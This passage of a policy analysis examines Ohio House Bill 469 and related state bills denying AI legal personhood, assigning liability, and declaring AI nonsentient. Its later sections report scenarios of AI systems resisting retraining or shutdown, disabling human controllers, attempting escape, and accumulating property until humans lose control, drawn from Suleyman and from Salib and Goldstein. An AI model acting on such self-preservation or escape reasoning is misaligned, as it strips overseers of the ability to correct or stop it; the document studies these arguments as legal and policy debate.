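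A company has a better defence if it can show that nobody was careless. Suppose the triage agent had passed every test, a nurse had reviewed its rankings, and it still failed in a way no one could have foreseen. Under negligence law, the patient would generally bear the loss. House Bill 469 would change that only if it makes owners strictly liable, meaning liable even when no one was at fault. Steinhauser's case for the bill is therefore strongest under that reading, which is also the one that would alarm developers most.

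TechNet, the trade group that opposed the bill, called its liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers. It also argued that existing product liability law already covers negligent or defective design, so new rules would only add uncertainty. But Scott said that product liability law generally doesn't cover software because software isn't tangible property.

Section 2307.71 of the Ohio Revised Code supports Scott because it limits a "product" to tangible personal property. A surgical robot would qualify, but a downloaded triage program probably wouldn't. The statute also excludes professionals who merely use a product while providing their services, so the patient's claim against the clinic would normally be for negligence or malpractice.

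A recent car crash case shows how serious the gap could be. Edward Deditch was hurt in 2019 when a driver who was switching between the Uber and Lyft apps hit his car. He sued both companies for negligence. Lyft conceded that its app wasn't a product under Ohio's product liability act, but argued that the act had still abolished his claim. Judge J. Philip Calabrese found no Ohio decision on whether the act blocks such claims about software, and asked the Ohio Supreme Court to answer the question in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Certification of a Question of Law* (2025). The Ohio Supreme Court declined by 4 votes to 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Split Ohio High Court Won't Intervene in Uber, Lyft Lawsuit* (2026).

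The Ohio Association for Justice and American Association for Justice, which represent lawyers for injured people, warned in their *Merit Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that if Lyft was right, people harmed by apps could not sue under the act or outside it. They argued that this would violate the Ohio constitution. TechNet's assurance that existing law is enough is hard to accept while the question remains open.

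Courts elsewhere haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In other Florida suits, over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

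House Bill 469 would probably fill the gap in Ohio law. Its defect rule applies to AI systems, including pure software, and the existing act abolishes only common-law claims (those based on court decisions), so it would not block claims created by a new statute. But the rule must be "consistent with principles of product liability", and a developer could argue that those principles exclude software in Ohio. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the defect rule covering very little, but one more sentence in the bill could remove the doubt.

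Filling the gap would create a problem for people who give software away. The existing act covers only products meant for sale or lease and manufacturers engaged in a business. House Bill 469 has neither limit. A student who posts a free triage model online would be its developer and manufacturer and, on the broad reading, its owner. She may not know that a clinic uses it. Scott said that liability would be a "significant burden" for any software company but could be prohibitive for open-source developers, and he asked for an exemption.

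But large companies also release models under open-source licences. An exemption based only on the licence would protect them as well as the student, and leave the clinic with more of the cost. An exemption for people who make no money from their software would fit Scott's concern better.

### An AI system with money and no known creator

Critics of the bill also worry about AI systems whose creators are dead or anonymous. For example, such a system might trade from rented servers and control a cryptocurrency wallet worth $5 million. It might spread false rumours about a small company to profit from the fall in its shares, causing the company to collapse. Under the bill, the victims could not hold the system liable, and the system could not own the $5 million. The critics argue that no court could then award the money to the victims.

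The property clause addresses part of the objection. It assigns an AI system's assets to whoever is responsible for the system, so the law would treat the $5 million as belonging to a human or a company. If the creator is dead, the victims could try to claim against the estate. If someone else has kept the agent running, the victims could sue that person as its operator and seek the money as the operator's property. The agent's practical control of the wallet wouldn't legally prevent a court from ordering the money seized, just as a locked safe doesn't prevent a court from ordering the seizure of a debtor's cash.

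This works less well if the creator died long before the harm, because Ohio sets short deadlines for claims against estates. It also fails if nobody can identify the creator or any operator. A court can award the coins but can't move them without the wallet's key, so the victims might need the server company's help to recover the key.

House Bill 469 would not take away a remedy that victims have now, because an AI system isn't a legal person today and can't be sued. But the bill would make a future remedy harder to create. Maritime law lets people bring a claim against a ship itself and have a court sell it to pay them, even when its owner is far away. Ohio could one day create a similar procedure for AI systems with assets, but section 1357.08 would void any attempt to hold such a system liable, so the legislature would first have to amend that section.

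### Missouri's attempts to fix the liability rules

Missouri legislators revised their version of the text in 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* replaces "owner" with "deployer" but keeps the old definition, including the word "creates", so it remains unclear whether a developer also counts as a deployer.

The same flaw weakens its open-source exemption. Someone who releases an AI system free under an approved open-source licence is no longer a "developer", but is still a "deployer" because they created the system. The committee also defined "end-user" as a person who relies on a system without controlling it, but used "user" in the liability rule. Another clause provides that a developer's wrongdoing shall not "impute liability to the developer", which would excuse developers from their own misconduct. The drafters presumably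 meant to protect the deployer. The Missouri House of Representatives' official summary repeats the mistake.

The committee's largest change would let companies show proper oversight by following state standards based on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. If Missouri had no such standards, following the NIST framework itself would be enough. A company that showed proper oversight this way would avoid criminal liability and punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) even for gross negligence, but it could still have to compensate the victim.

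This would give the clinic more certainty than Ohio's undefined "proper oversight". But NIST's framework is a general guide to managing risk and doesn't specify how often a nurse should check on patients with chest pain. A clinic could have complete paperwork and still leave the man waiting for three hours. The committee also dropped the clause on parent companies, so Missouri's ordinary rules on piercing the corporate veil would apply.

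A Missouri Senate bill, SB 1012, was tougher on companies. Bos (2026), in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, set out the objections of NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses. She objected most strongly to a section that declared AI systems products, because companies could then be liable for behaviour that nobody had programmed or predicted. This objection is hard to reconcile with TechNet's argument in Ohio, because declaring AI a product would change little if product liability law already covered AI.

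Bos also objected that anyone who "substantially modifies, fine-tunes, retrains, or materially alters" a system would become a developer, so a company could take on new liability by making a system safer. She has a good point about fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which is a common way to correct bad behaviour. Her example of a company that fixes a security hole is weaker, because a small repair may not be a substantial change.

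She also argued that the rule on labels such as "ethically trained" would discourage spending on safety, since careful and careless companies would face the same liability. Ohio's version, at least, covers only the label. A company could still present its safety work as evidence, and that work should also reduce the number of injuries it has to pay for.

Her last liability objection was to a ban on contracts that limit liability. She said companies need such contracts to share risk and buy insurance. House Bill 469 contains no such ban, so the developer of the triage agent could use its sales contract to make the clinic reimburse it for any patient's claim. A small clinic might have to accept that term to get the product.

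## Should a legislature declare that AI is not sentient?

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep AI systems from being legal persons. These laws deal only with legal status, not with what AI is or can feel. House Bill 469 and the Missouri bills that share its text would also declare AI systems nonsentient, a declaration no state has enacted.

### What other states have done

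Idaho acted first. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from being "granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) records that the bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and took effect on 1 July 2022.

AI was a side issue in that debate. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the sponsor, Rep. Tammy Nichols, mostly worried that activists would use personhood to obstruct farming and the use of natural resources. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and inanimate objects without exception. Humans are animals, and a company is arguably an inanimate object, so within a week she revised the draft to add the word "nonhuman" and protect companies.

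Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024, bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including AI, weather and "an astronomical object". The ban covers the rights and duties of companies as well as those of humans, so a Utah court could not treat an AI system as a kind of company either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law in January 2025. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the case that May because the court could not properly decide it.

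North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed the definition of "person" in their state codes, and both dropped stronger language from earlier versions. An early North Dakota draft declared an individual's rights "superior and not equal" to those of AI, animals and companies. The enacted text, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, only excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental elements from the definition. The governor signed it in April 2023, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1361* (2023).

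Tennessee considered a bill closer to Ohio's, then narrowed it. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* describes the sponsors' proposal to exclude AI from the legal meaning of "life" as well as "person". Sen. Mark Pody wanted to distinguish man-made systems from "God-created life", a reason much like Claggett's. The Senate rewrote the bill on 6 April 2026, as LegiList's *SB 837* (2025) shows, and kept only the rule that a "person" does not include AI, software or machines. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) lists final votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, and the measure became law later that month.

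Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill, described in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), would have denied AI systems legal personhood under the state's constitution and laws. Its sponsor, Rep. Cody Maynard, had said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill stalled in the Senate, but that Maynard hopes to bring some of his ideas back.

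Missouri's bills, which did include the declaration of nonsentience, all failed in 2026. Sen. Joe Nicola put a version into a wider bill on deepfakes and political advertising, according to Government Technology's *Missouri Lawmakers Consider Limits to AI Identity, Deepfakes*. Sen. Mike Moon sponsored another. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that Moon's definitions were unclear and would invite lawsuits. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a page that tracks AI law, attributes the failure of the state's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fear of losing nearly $900 million in federal money for rural broadband. Those reasons are unrelated to machine sentience, so the defeat is weak evidence of what Missouri legislators thought of the declaration.

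Rep. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat from Lexington, Kentucky, announced the newest proposal in September 2026. Her bill would confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. She is targeting people who use AI to commit crimes, as Buczek (2026) explains in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. Liebman found that the sponsors in Idaho and Utah shared a conservative political and religious outlook, but Camuel's bill suggests that the liability argument appeals more widely.

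### Status and sentience are separate questions

Liebman sets out two main theories of legal personhood, and neither requires sentience. The older theory, which the American jurist John Chipman Gray stated in 1909, is that a person is a subject of legal rights and duties. Under this theory, companies qualify, and a legislature could make anything else a person, such as a river or a computer, by giving it rights and duties.

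The legal philosopher Visa Kurki thinks this is too simple, because cruelty laws arguably give animals rights but no American court calls them persons. He treats personhood as a bundle of separate powers, burdens and protections. A healthy adult has nearly all of them. A baby can own property and is legally a victim if someone hurts it, but it can't sign a contract or be sued for breaking a vase. A dog has protection from cruelty and little else, which is too small a bundle to make it a person.

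Under Kurki's theory, Ohio's bans on owning property, running a company and bearing liability each exclude AI systems from one part of legal personhood, and each would work just as well if the systems could suffer. The declaration of nonsentience mainly excludes them from protection against cruelty.

Some philosophers tie legal personhood to sentience. Gary Francione, an animal rights scholar, argues that any being with good or bad experiences deserves to be a legal person. A legislator who agreed with him would have to settle whether AI is sentient before denying it personhood. But American courts have consistently refused to treat animals as legal persons.

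Cory Scott of Cleveland State University asked the committee to replace "sentience" with "consciousness", Evans reports. He argued that animals are sentient but nobody considers them "rational decision makers on matters of importance", and that consciousness implies "autonomy, reflective thought, self-awareness".

The effect of replacing "nonsentient" with "nonconscious" would depend on which meaning of "conscious" a court adopted. In the broad philosophical sense, declaring AI nonconscious would deny more than declaring it nonsentient. In Scott's narrower sense, it would not rule out a machine that felt pain but could not reflect on it. The substitution would change little in practice, because the bill already denies that AI has consciousness or self-awareness. It might also make the declaration look odd, since businesses buy AI agents because they can work with some autonomy. The bill's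 ban on AI holding company office addresses Scott's worry about decision-making more directly than either word.

### The case for a firm line

Supporters of these bills want courts to hold humans responsible. Nicola told a Missouri committee that state law would not let anyone say, "It's the machine's fault." His argument, like Claggett's, supports a liability rule and perhaps a ban on personhood, but not a finding about sentience.

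A better argument for the declaration is that it could keep unreliable evidence out of court. A company that trains a chatbot can greatly influence the chatbot's statements about its inner life. If a court ordered the company to delete a model built on stolen medical records, the company could present transcripts containing pleas for the model's survival. Both sides would then hire experts on machine consciousness. Under House Bill 469, the judge could refuse to hear any of this evidence. The company should lose under current law too, because no Ohio law protects a model's interest in survival, but the declaration would make the case shorter and cheaper.

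Legislators also want to protect users who mistake a chatbot for a person. Moon tried an AI companion called Pi and complained that it never told him he was wrong. At his bill's hearing, the psychologist Brittany Pratt said that her 8-year-old daughter had secretly asked a home assistant for advice about bullying and within two days trusted it over her parents. The Tennessee sponsors pointed to suicides among people who had formed intense attachments to chatbots.

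The best-known statement of this concern is *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. He warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of consciousness without having any experience. It could remember past conversations, claim to have feelings and appear to want things. Suleyman expected many users to believe it was conscious and to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which he thought would distract from the needs of humans and animals. He urged companies to stop designing products that seem conscious.

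A sentence in the Ohio Revised Code would do little for Pratt's daughter, who would never read it. Scott's other suggestion fits the problem better. He recommended borrowing from the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require AI systems to regularly remind users that the systems aren't human. Users would get the reminder during the conversation, and it would be true whether or not machines can feel.

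Suleyman has since argued, in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), that protecting the welfare of models is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Such a model might treat retraining or shutdown as an injury and try to avoid it. But this is a prediction about training methods, and House Bill 469 doesn't regulate what companies teach their models, so a developer could still teach a model that its welfare matters after Ohio had declared AI nonsentient.

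### The case against declaring it

Nobody has a test for machine consciousness that most experts accept. Scientists look for evidence of pain in animals through behaviour such as nursing a wound or giving up food to avoid a shock. These signs are less useful for a chatbot, because it has learned from human writing about pain and could describe a toothache convincingly whether or not it felt anything. Its denials prove little either, since a company can train it to deny having feelings.

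Researchers have therefore examined how AI systems work internally. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues used leading scientific theories of consciousness to derive a checklist of features to look for in an AI system. One such feature is a "global workspace", a limited-capacity store that makes selected information available to the rest of the system. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. They acknowledge as a weakness that their method assumes the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, since some philosophers think a living body is necessary.

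Long, Sebo and colleagues built on that work in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious, or capable of pursuing their own goals in a morally significant way, in the near future, though they did not argue that any were already conscious. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. They also warned that caring for machines that feel nothing could take resources from humans and animals.

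Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, describes some of it in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The figure is better evidence of uncertainty in the field than of the true odds, because AI researchers aren't experts on consciousness. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published research on structures inside its model that resemble emotions and affect the model's behaviour. The researchers cautioned that this didn't show the model felt anything.

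The Ohio declaration would apply to future AI systems as well as current ones. It may well be true of every system now in use, and it is almost certainly true of simple ones such as spellcheckers. But a legislature in 2026 can't have evidence about a system built in 2040 on principles nobody has thought of yet.

Rost objects that such laws include no means of correction. He overstates this by saying they permanently close the question, because any later legislature can repeal them. He also groups all the state laws together, although those in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee make no claim about consciousness that science could refute. His objection is strongest against the Ohio and Missouri texts, which declare that AI is not sentient. If that declaration turned out to be false, the beings it harmed could not vote or sue, and nothing in the law would prompt legislators to review it.

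Rost compares the bills with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using funds to promote gun control. The amendment didn't forbid research on gun violence, but Rost reports that funding for it fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is loose, as he partly concedes, because Congress controlled that agency's budget and House Bill 469 doesn't restrict research funding. A state agency might still decide not to study a question the legislature had declared settled.

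Anthropic's policy shows that a company can take precautions without settling whether AI is sentient. The company describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", but on 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective from 12 November, as reported in Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. If the models feel nothing, it does users very little harm. House Bill 469 would not affect the ban, because the ban is a term of service between a company and its customers. Anthropic could therefore still close an Ohio user's account for cruelty to a model that state law declared nonsentient.

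The bill's declaration that AI is not sentient would bind courts. Critics imagine an advanced AI system that passes every test of competence, reports that it is suffering and asks for release. The system could not sue, and the declaration would hinder an animal welfare group that tried to help it. Critics also say that a capable system with no lawful way to improve its situation might break the law to do so.

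### Rights as a way to keep humans safe

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein developed that last point in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems that can make long-term plans and whose goals differ from ours. Humans would have reason to switch such a system off or retrain it before it became dangerous. The system, expecting this, would have reason to disable its human controllers first. Both sides would be better off leaving each other alone, but neither could trust the other to do so, and each would do better by attacking no matter what the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

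They propose making peace more profitable by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them, as companies can. For an AI agent that wants computing time for its own project but can't own anything, an escape attempt with a 10 percent chance of success may be the best option. If it could earn $1,000 a week writing software and spend the money on computing, a failed escape would cost it that income. Its customers would also lose the software it writes for them if they shut it down. The prospect of more deals gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, much as trade can for two hostile countries.

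Salib and Goldstein think that a right to be free from cruelty would do little for safety, because it creates no such gains from trade. Their case doesn't depend on sentience, since an agent that felt nothing could still pursue goals and respond to incentives. They therefore have no objection to the declaration itself. Their proposal conflicts with the bans on personhood and property, which AI welfare researchers could more easily accept, at least for now.

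The proposal has serious problems. Trade protects humans only while they have something to offer or can still punish an attack. A system far more capable than its trading partners might find it easier to take what it wanted than to trade for it. Owning property could also help an AI system reach that point sooner. If it worked around the clock and copied itself, it could buy more computing power, hire people and pay lobbyists, and humans might gradually lose control without it breaking any law.

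Companies could also abuse the arrangement. Liebman cites Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who warned in 2017 that powerful people could exploit legal personhood for machines. If a developer secretly controlled its agent's goals, the developer would in effect own the agent's bank account, while the agent, as a separate legal person, would take the blame. Claggett wants to prevent this kind of liability shield. The plan also assumes that an agent has fairly stable goals of its own. If developers learn to train systems whose goals reliably match their users' goals, there will be no conflict for contracts to settle.

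Suleyman fears losing control of AI, as Salib and Goldstein do, but he gives the opposite advice. He would avoid giving machines any sense that they have interests to defend. Salib and Goldstein expect some machines to have goals that conflict with ours whatever developers intend, and want those machines to have something to lose. Their advice is for systems more independent than those Ohio's courts now face, so a state could reasonably deny personhood today but want the chance to reconsider.

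### Denying personhood with a date for review

Ohio could keep the ban on personhood, remove the statements about sentience and consciousness, and require a later legislature to revisit the subject. This would be easy to draft. Section 1357.02 would be reduced to a rule that no AI system may have the status of a person or any form of legal personhood, much like the laws in Utah and Tennessee. The clauses on marriage, company office, property and liability could stay as they are.

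Without the declaration that AI is not sentient, Claggett would lose the word "forever", and judges would lose a quick way to reject evidence about a machine's feelings. Judges could still dismiss most claims based on those feelings because the machine would have no standing to bring them and no statute would protect it. These losses seem small compared with the benefit of removing a factual claim that the legislature can't support.

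Rost suggests two ways to arrange a review. The first is a sunset clause, under which the ban would expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Expiry would not by itself make AI systems legal persons, since Ohio's general definition of "person" doesn't mention them and courts would still have to be persuaded. The second is a trigger that would require the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed. A trigger ties the review more closely to the evidence, but it fails if no such body takes up the question.

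Britain has legislated on animal sentience without making animals legal persons. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee to report on whether government policy takes proper account of animals' welfare. The act covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives, and it lets ministers add other invertebrates. Rost therefore isn't quite right that Britain set up the committee rather than legislate which species qualify. The original bill covered only vertebrates, and the government added the other two groups after a review of the scientific evidence led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who later co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

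For AI, ten years is probably too long to wait. ChatGPT was less than three years old when Claggett introduced his bill. A fixed review every four years, preceded by a short public report from scientists and lawyers, would cost little and wouldn't need an outside body to start it. The ban could stay in force during each review, so businesses would still know who was responsible for their AI systems.
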